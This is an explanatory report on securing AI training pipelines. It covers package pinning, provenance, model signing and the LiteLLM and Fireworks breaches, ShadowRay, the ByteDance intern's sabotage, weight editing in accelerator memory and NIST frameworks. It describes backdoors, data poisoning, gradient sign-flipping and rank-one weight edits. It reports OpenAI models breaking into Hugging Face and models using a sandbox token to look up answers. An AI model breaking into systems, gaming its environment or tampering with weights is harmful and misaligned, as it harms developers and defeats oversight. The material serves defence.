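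Safetensors protects the computer that loads a model file, but it does not prevent the model itself from behaving maliciously. A backdoor trained into a checkpoint works exactly as before when the checkpoint is saved as safetensors.

### Pinned versions and hashes

None of the usual defences would have stopped all of these attacks:

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Malicious pickle file |
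|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | Yes, for users who had pinned an earlier version | Yes, for the same users | Only if the attacker swapped the file after the user pinned it |
| Build provenance | Yes, if users had required it | Probably not | No |
| Signatures | Yes, if users had required them | No | Only if the attacker was impersonating a known developer |
| Bill of materials | No, but it would have sped up the clean-up | No, but it would have sped up the clean-up | No, but it could help find copies |

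Pinning means specifying the exact version of each package to install. A tool creates a lock file that lists every package, including indirect dependencies, with its version and the hash of its file. The installer downloads each file, recalculates the hash and stops if it doesn't match the one in the lock file. LiteLLM's official Docker image used pinned packages in March, and its users were safe.

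Pinning a package by version number alone is weaker than also pinning its hash. Someone with a stolen publishing token could once add a malicious file to an old release on PyPI, and users who had pinned that release might have received it. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a post by its security developer Seth Larson, quoted by Willison. Larson knew of no attack that had used this method.

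Hash checking would not have protected anyone who updated their lock file during either attack, because the lock file would have recorded the malicious file's hash and every later check would have passed. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases from the last few days. Three days would have been long enough, since PyPI removed the malicious versions within three hours both times. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so some update tools skip it for them.

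The tools that build and test software need pinning as well. If LiteLLM had pinned a clean copy of Trivy, the March attackers would not have got LiteLLM's passwords this way. PyPI recommends pinning such tools by the hash of their source code, because whoever controls a project can move a version label to different code.

Teams can also pin model files and datasets to a specific version. This would protect them if someone later took over the uploader's account, but not if the uploader was the attacker.

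### Build provenance

For software packages, provenance is a signed record. The main standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The service that builds the package records the source code it started from, the instructions it followed and the hash of the result. A user's software then checks the signature, compares the recorded hash with that of the downloaded file, and confirms that the source and build service are as expected.

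SLSA has three levels for builds. The first requires only a record of how the software was built. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign that record, so that a developer cannot simply write one on a laptop. The third requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the build steps. This level is meant to rule out designs like the shared environment that let Trivy read LiteLLM's publishing passwords.

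The March attackers uploaded their packages without using LiteLLM's build system, so they could not have produced a valid provenance record from it. A user who required one would have rejected both versions. But LiteLLM only began adding SLSA provenance after the attack, and most users do not check for it. PyPI also recommends Trusted Publishers, a system that gives a build service a short-lived token for each release. This leaves no permanent publishing password to steal, and it lets users see when a release did not come from the normal build process.

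In October, the attackers used the real build system, so a provenance record would have correctly listed LiteLLM's pipeline as the package's builder. But they had changed where the release system fetched its code. A record might have exposed this if it named the source repository and the user's software checked that name, but a record that named only the release system's own repository would have looked normal.

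SLSA also has levels for source code, and the highest requires two trusted people to review each change. The October attackers had tokens from two engineers and the account's owner, so they could have supplied both approvals.

A developer could make a similar record for a training run, with hashes of the data, the code and the starting checkpoint. The record would help investigators find every model trained on a dataset that turned out to be bad.

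### Model signing

OpenSSF also has a specification for signing models. The developer's software calculates a hash for every file in the model, puts the hashes into a list and signs the list. The user recalculates the hashes and checks two things:

$$H(f_i)=h_i \ \text{ for every file } f_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Verify}(pk,\,h_1,\dots,h_n,\,\sigma)=1$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, the $h_i$ are the hashes on the list, $\sigma$ is the signature and $pk$ is the signer's public key. Together the two checks prove that somebody with the matching private key signed these files, but neither check involves the model's behaviour.

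The user also has to know whose key to expect, because someone who uploads a malicious pickle file can sign it with their own key and the signature will be valid. Signing helps against an attacker who replaces a well-known developer's model without having the developer's key, such as someone who breaks into the site that hosts it.

Signing did not prevent the second LiteLLM attack. The company admitted that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Since November it has used keyless signing, in which the build system proves its identity and receives a temporary certificate, so there is no stored signing key to steal. But an attacker who took over the pipeline, as in October, would still get a valid signature.

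A valid signature does not prove that the signer's accounts were secure, that the file is safe to load, or that the training data was clean. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data will sign a model with a backdoor.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a list of a product's components and their versions. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI, so the list can include the base model, the training datasets and their licences as well as the software packages.

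A list of installed packages and their versions does not block attacks, but it can make the response to one much faster. In March, companies had to find out whether they had installed either of two malicious versions of LiteLLM, perhaps through another package that depended on it. LiteLLM published scripts that searched the logs of every automated job in a company's GitHub or GitLab account. With an up-to-date list, a company could have quickly searched for the two version numbers instead.

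Component lists often leave out the tools used to make a product. Trivy was part of LiteLLM's build process but not of the package itself, so an ordinary component list would probably not have mentioned it. The lists also depend on the honesty of whoever writes them. An uploader who hides a backdoor in a model can just as easily leave the poisoned dataset off the list.

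## Intrusion and sabotage inside the training cluster

Attackers can get into a training cluster, the group of connected servers that does the training, through a malicious package, stolen credentials, or a server that accepts commands from anyone on the internet. Some attackers already work for the company.

### What a cluster consists of

Most of the calculation happens on accelerators, processors such as Nvidia's H200 that do many multiplications at once. A server typically has eight accelerators and a host, an ordinary computer that loads the data and gives the accelerators instructions. The weights are in the accelerators' memory during training, and anyone with full control of the host can usually read or change them there.

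A job scheduler divides the servers among researchers, who submit programs for it to run. An attacker who can submit a job can run code on those servers without exploiting a bug, because the scheduler is designed to run users' code.

Datasets, code and checkpoints sit in shared storage that every server can normally reach, so a malicious job on one server may be able to change files that all the others use. Programs reach the storage through service accounts, which are accounts for software rather than people. A training run that lasts weeks cannot be paused each time a login needs a code from someone's phone, so these accounts often use keys that stay valid for months.

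Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. It works even when the server is off, and security software running on the server generally cannot inspect it.

Companies often guard training clusters less strictly than the production systems that serve customers. They usually review production code before deploying it, but researchers may change an experiment many times a day, and reviewing every change would slow them down badly. Researchers also share folders and install packages freely. Security software can slow an expensive cluster, and failed experiments don't lead to customer complaints.

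### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI runs and trains open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it found an intruder using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, where customers had stored keys and tokens for other services (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the credentials.

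Fireworks started to contain the intrusion that day, but on 7 October an attacker used the compromised credentials to read driving-licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. The credentials were valid, and Uber's alerts never fired. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut the connection. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) reports that at least 7,870 people were affected across three US states.

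The second intrusion came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. Criminals attacked the provider on 23 October and reached the development machines the next day, where they ran an unauthorised program. Fireworks has said little about this program except that it exposed more customer data. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders accessed datasets, invoices and internal company data. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files.

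In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or training data. A month later it reported that the early October intruder had reached datasets and unfinished model weights in a limited number of accounts. So a company's statement that it has found no evidence of access is weak reassurance if it comes days after a break-in.

Fireworks revoked the affected credentials, removed unnecessary permissions and tightened its network. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading training datasets themselves and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese summary of the company's November bulletin. Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and has seen no successful attack on its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

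Customers found out more slowly. Fireworks first contacted Notion, a workplace software company, on 2 November and told it four days later that intruders might have accessed Notion customers' data. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

Fireworks blames a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it. The business can be lucrative. Greig cites investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Such thieves have little reason to alter a customer's model, because doing so might draw attention to them. But the public statements cover only what the intruders accessed, and do not rule out that someone changed a dataset or a set of weights.

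### How stolen training data led to malware

Cursor, a company that makes coding software, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket. The bucket held records of users' sessions with coding agents, which Cursor was permitted to use for training. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes what happened after an attacker got the key:

1. The attacker copied records from the bucket. A small number contained credentials that nobody had removed.
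2. With these credentials, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, and found old source code, customer support data and more credentials.
3. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen credential to put malicious copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the server that delivers extensions to Cursor's users.

The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. Cursor replaced every credential in use on its internal systems and moved its work away from Fireworks.

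The key to the bucket was read-only, so the attacker could not have used it to poison the records. Cursor also ships its own program from a separate system, which the attacker never reached. But reading the training data was enough to start a chain of events that ended in software tampering. Developers who filter personal information out of their training data have an equally good reason to filter out passwords.

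David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind the Uber, Cursor and Notion incidents.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, Chinese social media users accused an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, of sabotaging colleagues' training runs. They claimed the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 accelerators and cost tens of millions of dollars.

ByteDance confirmed on 19 October that an intern had maliciously interfered with a research project's training runs, but called the figures seriously exaggerated. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products or large language models. It had dismissed the intern in August and informed the intern's university and industry bodies. The company later said the intern had tampered with code in June and July over a grievance about how the team shared its computing resources. The intern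 reportedly denied responsibility.

Anonymous accusers published a much more detailed account on GitHub. They said the intern had hidden malicious code in checkpoint files, killed colleagues' jobs at random, and altered the cluster's copy of PyTorch, including the part that updates the weights. They also said the intern had attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault, then adjusted the attack to avoid their fixes. ByteDance has not confirmed these details, but the methods would work. Checkpoints in the pickle format can run code when loaded, and a change to a shared copy of PyTorch affects every job that uses it.

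Such sabotage need not crash anything. In simplified form, a training step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the current weights, $g_t$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose that a saboteur reverses the sign on a random fraction $p$ of the steps. If the gradients are all similar, average progress per step falls to $(1-2p)$ of its normal value. Reversing one step in ten would cost 20% of the progress. The training would still appear to work, and the team might conclude that its idea was bad.

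A saboteur can hide deliberate crashes among ordinary ones. K2-Horizon's training run was so unstable that a few extra crashes would hardly have stood out.

In November 2024, ByteDance sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. No judgment seems to have become public, so the accusations are still only ByteDance's version. The sum is far below the rumoured losses, which fits ByteDance's claim that the rumours were exaggerated, although a company may not sue for everything it lost.

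Background checks would probably not have helped. The intern was a talented researcher whose first-author paper won a best paper award that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Restricting write access is more promising, because researchers need to read a shared copy of PyTorch but seldom need to change it, and few need to write to a colleague's checkpoints.

Insiders also steal confidential information. In 2024, US prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding with copying more than 500 confidential files, many of them about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. According to the indictment, Ding pasted the material into a notes app and converted it to PDFs before uploading it to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Engineers like Ding need to read such files to do their jobs, so removing access is a less practical defence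 against theft than against sabotage.

### ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source program that spreads work across many servers, and many companies use it for training. Anyone who could reach its job interface over the network could run a program on those servers without a password.

Security researchers reported this as a vulnerability in 2023, along with several others. This one received the number CVE-2023-48022 and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed the others but disputed it. The company argued that Ray is meant to run the code people give it, and that the documentation told users to keep Ray on a network only trusted people could reach.

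In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using the open interface for at least seven months. It called the campaign ShadowRay and found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners, and the clusters exposed database passwords and tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face. With the right Hugging Face token, an attacker could replace a company's published model. Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet.

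Oligo reported a second wave of attacks in November 2025. The attackers used compromised clusters to find and attack other open ones, so the infection could spread by itself. They limited their mining to about 60% of a machine's processing power to make it less noticeable. When GitLab removed the account that hosted their code, they moved to GitHub. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, though the attackers probably compromised far fewer.

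Anyscale was right that a scheduler has to run code and that its documentation warned users. But a design whose security depends on every user reading that documentation was bound to fail for some of them. The dispute also did harm, because some security scanners leave out disputed vulnerabilities, so companies that relied on them got no warning. Ray 2.52, released around the time of the second wave, added an option to require an access token for submitting jobs, but the option was off by default, so clusters that nobody reconfigured stayed open.

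Oligo warned that attackers could use the same access to tamper with data and models, but the activity it documented was mainly cryptocurrency mining and credential theft.

### Altering weights through hardware and firmware

In October 2026, Eclypsium, a company that sells protection for hardware and firmware (the built-in software that controls a device), published research on a way to change a model without touching its files. Normal checks verify a model file before loading it. The weights then sit in memory, where a "sufficiently privileged component" can alter them, according to Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

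Eclypsium demonstrated the attack twice on Nvidia equipment, according to the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞. In one demonstration, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights, which raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack takes less than a minute. Nvidia took part in the research, which showed that traditional security controls can miss such a compromise, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026).

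Two independent hardware experts endorsed the findings, but Nvidia played down the danger. Its spokesman said the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks this route. The two positions are compatible because the attack works once somebody has enough control over the machine, and good protection makes that control harder to get.

Other parts of Eclypsium's case are hypothetical. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes the company's warning that a subtle change could make a model write code with weak security checks. Geller also reports that the host is the easiest target, so an attacker may not need to tamper with firmware at all. Eclypsium's *securing supply chains for genai models and hardware* argues that a backdoor in the management controller of an Nvidia server could control the models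 and training datasets on that server. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in widely used controller software to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. This supports the claim that attackers could break in through the controller, but nobody has reported a real attacker going on to alter a model.

A different security vendor showed how precise such an edit can be. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, used a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in the accelerator's memory. They used a published technique called Rank-One Model Editing, which treats a layer of the model as a table that turns an internal code for a subject into facts about it. If $W$ is the layer's weights, $k$ the code for the subject and $v$ the output the attacker wants, the new weights are

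$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $W'k=v$, so the layer produces the output the attacker chose. The technique sets $u$ so that $u^{\top}k'$ is close to zero for most other subjects $k'$, which leaves their outputs nearly unchanged. A test on unrelated questions would therefore probably miss the change.

Most security tools monitor the host's processor and miss changes on the accelerator. Stojaczyk and Tinoco sell a sensor that links each program on the accelerator to the Python code that started it. This link would matter even more in training, where the weights change legitimately at every step, so a change can look suspicious only because of where it came from.

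All of these demonstrations concerned finished models. Reloading the original file normally removes changes made to a model's weights in memory. During training, however, the system would save the altered weights in the next checkpoint and calculate the checkpoint's hash from them, so every later check of the file would pass. Further training might undo the change, but nobody seems to have tested this.

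### Theft and tampering

Most publicly reported incidents involve theft. The intruders at Fireworks took data and access, while the ShadowRay attackers and the criminals behind the LiteLLM attacks took credentials and computing power. The clear exception is the ByteDance case, which involved an employee with an alleged grievance rather than a criminal looking for money.

The record probably understates tampering, since stolen accounts run up bills and extortionists announce themselves, while a backdoor is meant to stay hidden.

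Stealing a model also moves far more data than poisoning one. Copying the 758 gigabytes of K2-Horizon's largest model over a one-gigabit connection would take about an hour and 40 minutes, and a company can set an alarm for outgoing transfers of that size. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments come to roughly 1.7 megabytes of text. That is smaller than a single photograph from many phones, and too small for a traffic-based alarm to detect on the way in.

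Tampering is harder than stealing weights in some ways. The attacker needs write access, not just read access, and has to know what to change. Later training may also undo the change. A developer who discovers tampering can return to a clean checkpoint and retrain, at a cost, but cannot undo a theft of weights.

The two also make each other easier, as in Cursor's case. A thief with a copy of the weights can test edits on it, then return and make one that works to the original. Companies that protect their weights mainly against copying, the danger that RAND's security levels address, still need separate limits on who can write to them.

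### Finding out whether a model has changed

Nobody has reported that any of these incidents changed a released model. Hubs for models and datasets are also targets. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts. They reached internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

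How much this absence of evidence is worth depends on the records a company keeps. Ordinary login records show who entered a system, but investigators need more to establish whether a model is still the one its developers meant to train:

| Possible change | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Someone edited the training data | Hashes of every data file from before the intrusion, and a log of every write to storage |
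| Someone replaced a checkpoint | A hash from the moment of saving, which the system compares when it loads the file |
| Someone altered the code or a shared package | Hashes of all the software each job actually used |
| Someone submitted a job | Scheduler logs that tie every job to a verified person or service account |
| Someone changed the weights in memory | Accelerator logs, or a repeat of that part of the training |

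The records have to be stored where the intruder cannot edit them, which may mean outside the training team's control if the intruder is an insider. They also have to go back far enough to show how an attack began. The first ShadowRay attacks ran for at least seven months before Oligo described them, and by then a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost those from the start of the attacks.

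Repeating part of the training is the strongest check on changes in memory. Each step depends on the current weights $\theta_t$, the batch of data $B_t$ and the random numbers $s_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=F(\theta_t,B_t,s_t)$$

An investigator who has all three can start from one checkpoint, run the same steps on a trusted machine and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If nobody interfered, the two should match.

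In practice they often differ slightly, because computers round numbers and accelerators may add them in a different order each time. In the common 32-bit format, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. Such differences grow over many steps. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training, and the repeat run usually needs the same type and arrangement of accelerators. Without an exact match, the investigator has to tolerate small differences, and a careful attacker could try to hide a change among them.

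Repeating a whole training run would double its cost, so a developer would repeat only a sample of it. Repeating a random 5% of the intervals between checkpoints has only a 5% chance of catching a change made in a single interval. The method is more useful after a known intrusion, when investigators can repeat just the hours in which the attacker had access.

A perfect match does not show that the training data is clean. If someone had poisoned the dataset before the run, the repeat would use the same data and produce the same backdoor. Repeating the run with the same altered copy of PyTorch would also reproduce the sabotage, so investigators need clean copies of both the data and the software.

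## NIST's risk frameworks for AI

No company can guard against every attack equally well, and the hashes, logs and clean copies that reveal tampering cost money to keep. Risk frameworks help organisations decide what to protect first. NIST publishes two voluntary frameworks relevant to AI training. Its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) covers every kind of harm an AI system might do, from unfair loan decisions to leaked data. Its Cybersecurity Framework covers attacks on any kind of computer system, and NIST is adapting it to AI in a draft called the Cyber AI Profile.

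### How the AI RMF works

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress called for in a 2020 law, is for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any industry. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One is being "secure and resilient", and the others include safety, reliability, transparency, privacy and fairness.

NIST calls a system secure if it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. It calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected events or at least fail safely. Its list of common security concerns includes data poisoning and the theft of models and training data through the system's endpoints. In this kind of theft, an attacker sends a finished model many queries and reconstructs the model or its data from the answers. NIST refers readers to its general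 cybersecurity guidance for cases where an intruder copies the weights from storage.

The working part of the framework has four functions, which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. A hospital that wanted to fine-tune an open model on its patient records might use them like this:

1. **Govern.** The hospital decides who is responsible for the model, how much risk it will accept and what it expects of suppliers. This function applies throughout.
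2. **Map.** It writes down what the model is for, lists the parts, including the base model and any outside datasets, and works out what could go wrong with each.
3. **Measure.** It tests for those risks and tracks them over time.
4. **Manage.** It ranks the risks and acts on the worst, perhaps by choosing a different base model.

Each subcategory describes an outcome, a state of affairs that should hold, and leaves the organisation to work out how to get there. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) warns that the actions are not a checklist and need not happen in order. Only one of the 72 subcategories is specifically about security. These five bear most directly on training:

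| Subcategory | Outcome | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 2.3 | The organisation has documented issues of scientific integrity, including "data collection and selection (e.g., availability, representativeness, suitability)" | Whether anyone checks the data for tampering |
| MAP 4.2 | "Internal risk controls for components of the AI system" are on record, including those for third-party technology | Which controls, and whether they work |
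| GOVERN 6.2 | "Contingency processes are in place" for incidents in high-risk third-party data or AI systems | What counts as high-risk, and how fast the process must work |
| MEASURE 2.7 | "AI system security and resilience … are evaluated and documented" | Which attacks to test, and what result is acceptable |
| MANAGE 3.2 | "Pre-trained models which are used for development are monitored" during regular maintenance | What to look for |

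None of the 72 subcategories in the core of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework mentions poisoning, backdoors, weights or checkpoints. MAP 2.3's examples on data collection and selection are availability, representativeness and suitability, which come from statistics rather than security, and a poisoned dataset can meet all three.

The framework also makes allowance for risks that are hard to test. NIST's *Measure*, part of an online Playbook of suggestions, advises organisations to document any risks they "will not – or cannot" measure. This is arguably the honest approach to backdoors, since no scanner can show that a large language model is free of them. But a company could also record a risk as unmeasured when it could easily have checked for it.

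### The generative AI profile and the revision

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI. A profile applies a general framework to one technology or industry. This one covers 12 risks, including "information security" and "value chain and component integration" (problems with suppliers), and suggests just over 200 actions. The AI Alliance, an industry group, explains that each action has its own identifier and a list of the risks it addresses.

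The profile is much more concrete than the AI RMF. Under MEASURE 2.7, it suggests assessing threats such as backdoors, compromised software dependencies and stolen weights, and having testers attack the system to see how well it resists poisoning and other attacks. Under MANAGE 3.1, it suggests testing the supply chain for poisoned data and malware.

The profile recommends that organisations use contracts that let them evaluate a supplier's processes, and that they list every third party with access to their content. It also recommends that their inventories of AI systems record where the data came from, with signatures and version numbers, and which base model each system uses. Much of its other advice on provenance covers how to trace and label the content that AI systems produce.

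The profile gives no method or pass mark for any of these tests, so a company could follow the advice carefully and still release a model with a backdoor.

NIST is revising the AI RMF. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These removals don't affect the parts about security. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces the revision but gives no date, and NIST will update the Playbook only after that. In April 2026, the agency released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

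Since autumn 2026, US agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page updated in September 2026, still lists the AI RMF under its old name. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the AI 100-2 taxonomy of attacks that uses the new wording.

### The Cybersecurity Framework and the Cyber AI Profile

NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) in 2014 and released version 2.0 in 2024. It has six functions and 106 subcategories, which describe outcomes. Govern, which shares its name with a function of the AI RMF, covers strategy, policy and suppliers. Identify covers understanding the organisation's assets and the threats it faces, Protect covers safeguards, and Detect covers finding attacks. Respond and Recover cover what to do afterwards. In a training cluster, Protect might include limiting who can write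 to the checkpoints, and Recover might include restoring a clean one.

An organisation using the CSF describes which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then plans how to close the gap. NIST also publishes community profiles, which set out what organisations in a similar position should consider for each outcome. The profile for AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is a preliminary draft, published in December 2025 mainly to get comments on its direction.

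The draft has three focus areas, each with its own column of advice for every subcategory:

- **Secure** is about protecting AI systems, including their data, supply chains and the machines that train them.
- **Defend** is about using AI for cybersecurity, for example to sort through thousands of alerts.
- **Thwart** is about resisting attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

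Each column also gives the subcategory a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 ("foundational"). In the draft, "foundational" does not mean low priority. Organisations should normally address subcategories rated 1 first. Megas and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective, based on expert judgement and observations in the field.

The draft is meant for both developers and users of AI, but it seems to be written mainly for users. Its examples under Secure are restaurants that forecast demand, insurers that set premiums and power grids that balance loads. A company that runs its own training cluster has to work out how much of the advice applies to the cluster.

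### What the draft advises on data, suppliers and machines

These six entries matter most for a training pipeline:

| Entry | Outcome, in brief | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.SC-01 | The organisation has a programme for supply chain risk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GV.SC-03 | That programme is part of its wider risk management | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GV.SC-06 | It investigates suppliers before signing a contract | 2 | 3 | 3 |
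| GV.SC-07 | It monitors suppliers' risks throughout the relationship | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ID.AM-01 | It keeps an inventory of its hardware | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| ID.AM-03 | It keeps a map of its network traffic | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The main entry on data provenance is GV.SC-01. Under Secure, it advises giving the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware. It treats all training data as part of the supply chain, along with the environment a model trains in during reinforcement learning. Including the environment is useful because a developer might check every dataset but forget the sandboxes. K2-Horizon's developers had this kind of problem when a token in their sandboxes let models look up the answers.

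The entry's advice on poisoning is under Defend. Megas and colleagues describe a model that monitors a company's network for intruders and keeps learning from daily activity. An attacker could repeatedly set off its alarm without doing any damage. The model might learn to treat this behaviour as a false alarm and fail to flag it in a real attack. The draft suggests either not letting the model learn while in use or validating the data it learns from.

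It also tells organisations to verify the integrity of training data, but again only in the Defend column. A developer who read only the Secure column of GV.SC-01 would learn that provenance matters but see no mention of poisoning. NIST asked commenters whether it should publish the three columns separately. Doing so would make such gaps easier to miss.

GV.SC-03 advises treating data with "the same gravity as software supply chains". The draft does not explain how, and software security methods do not transfer easily to data. A hash check works well for a software package, which should never change after release, but Carlini and colleagues found that it would reject many harmless web images.

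Under GV.SC-06, which covers investigating suppliers, buyers should consider how trustworthy a supplier is and make sure that its training methods and input data are "accessible and transparent". Taken literally, this would rule out most commercial models. The entry has no advice for a buyer whose supplier refuses to share this information.

The related entry on contracts, GV.SC-05, suggests requiring vendors of defensive AI tools to disclose the scope of their models and data, and to help during incidents. It proposes no deadline for notifying customers. Fireworks AI first contacted Notion more than a week after detecting its second intrusion, and a contract with a fixed deadline might have shortened that delay.

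The draft has little guidance on securing the machines that train models. ID.AM-01 recommends that an organisation keep an inventory of the accelerators it uses for AI-enabled cyber defence, so that it has enough computing power and can contain incidents faster. For accelerators that train models, the Secure column contains only the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". An inventory of these accelerators would be just as useful, for example to find every server with a vulnerable management controller.

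ID.AM-03 is the most practical of the six. It sorts network traffic by whether it comes from people inside the organisation, ordinary automated processes, AI tools, or outside. It also recommends tracking connections to model hubs and dataset sources to catch supply chain attacks. A company that knew its normal traffic might have noticed the malware in LiteLLM sending data to an unfamiliar address in March 2026. The method is much weaker against poisoned data, because downloading a poisoned dataset from the usual site looks like any other download.

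"Standard cybersecurity practices apply" also appears under Secure in seven of the ten supply chain entries, and under Thwart in all ten. In GV.SC-07, it appears alongside the highest priority rating. Megas and colleagues explain that managing suppliers is largely the same for AI but remains extremely important. This is fair for stolen passwords and malicious packages, since the LiteLLM attacks succeeded through ordinary weaknesses. It is less convincing for suppliers of training data, because data can be harmful without containing any code.

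### What commenters asked for

Slides for the project's first workshop (NIST, 2025) list early comments that described data as the "Crown Jewel" and "the weakest link", and the AI supply chain as the next big battleground. The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, including those from a second workshop in January 2026. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reports that two industry groups it runs supported the project, partly because so many organisations already use the CSF.

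Participants at the January workshop on NIST's Cyber AI Profile wanted it to avoid overly specific guidelines because the technology changes so fast. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time among the key themes. Participants also wanted worked examples, more on AI agents, and resources detailed enough for small organisations to use. NIST also heard that testing AI systems was a common difficulty, and that signatures, certification and bills of materials for AI could protect integrity across the supply chain.

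These requests are hard to satisfy together. Advice that never goes out of date is usually too general to follow without help, and small companies are the least able to fill in the details. NIST could keep the profile general and put the details in other documents, which it can update more often.

The agency held three online sessions in the spring. The second dealt with technical content and the third with roles and formats. For the first, on 28 April, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) set out two disputes. One was over the priority ratings, because commenters wanted clearer definitions and an explanation of how NIST had chosen them. NIST offered four options:

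1. Keep the three levels and define them better.
2. Add a fourth level for the most urgent work.
3. Rate how far each entry differs from ordinary cybersecurity instead.
4. Drop the ratings.

NIST preferred to drop the priority ratings. It argued that they would soon be out of date, that a profile without them would suit more organisations, and that a rating under Defend could refer to an opportunity, a risk or both. The ratings do have problems. The draft gives a 2 to setting up a supply chain programme and a 1, the higher priority, to making that programme part of wider risk management, so an organisation that followed the ratings would try to integrate the programme before setting it up. But without ratings, a small company would face 106 outcomes with no suggestion of where to begin.

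The other dispute was over the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which commenters found ambiguous. NIST proposed to write instead that it had identified no AI-specific considerations. Under its preferred definition, this would still mean that an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient for AI systems, within acceptable risk. That goes too far, because there may be AI-specific problems that NIST has not identified. An alternative definition on the same slides would have included a reminder for organisations to make sure their safeguards covered their AI components.

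NIST plans to publish an initial public draft next, then hold another workshop and publish a final version, possibly with a second draft in between. In mid-November 2026, nearly ten months after the comment period closed, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

### Outcomes without thresholds

Kovrr's *Four Questions That Make the NIST AI RMF Defensive* (2026) points out that an organisation can satisfy every function of the AI RMF and suffer a breach the following week. Kovrr sells risk-management products, so it has a reason to find the framework incomplete, but the framework's wording supports the claim. No test result counts as failing MEASURE 2.7. A hospital could meet it by running three standard benchmarks on a downloaded model and filing the scores as its security evaluation, although such benchmarks seldom expose a backdoor.

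Kovrr also notes that the framework is not presented as a test of whether a system is well defended. For each function, Kovrr recommends asking a question that calls for evidence of defence as well as paperwork. For MEASURE 2.7, a customer could ask which attacks the developer tried and how often they worked.

NIST designed its AI risk framework to be voluntary, applicable to any sector or use, and flexible enough for organisations of every size. A single standard strict enough for a company training a frontier model would be far too strict for a restaurant forecasting burger sales.

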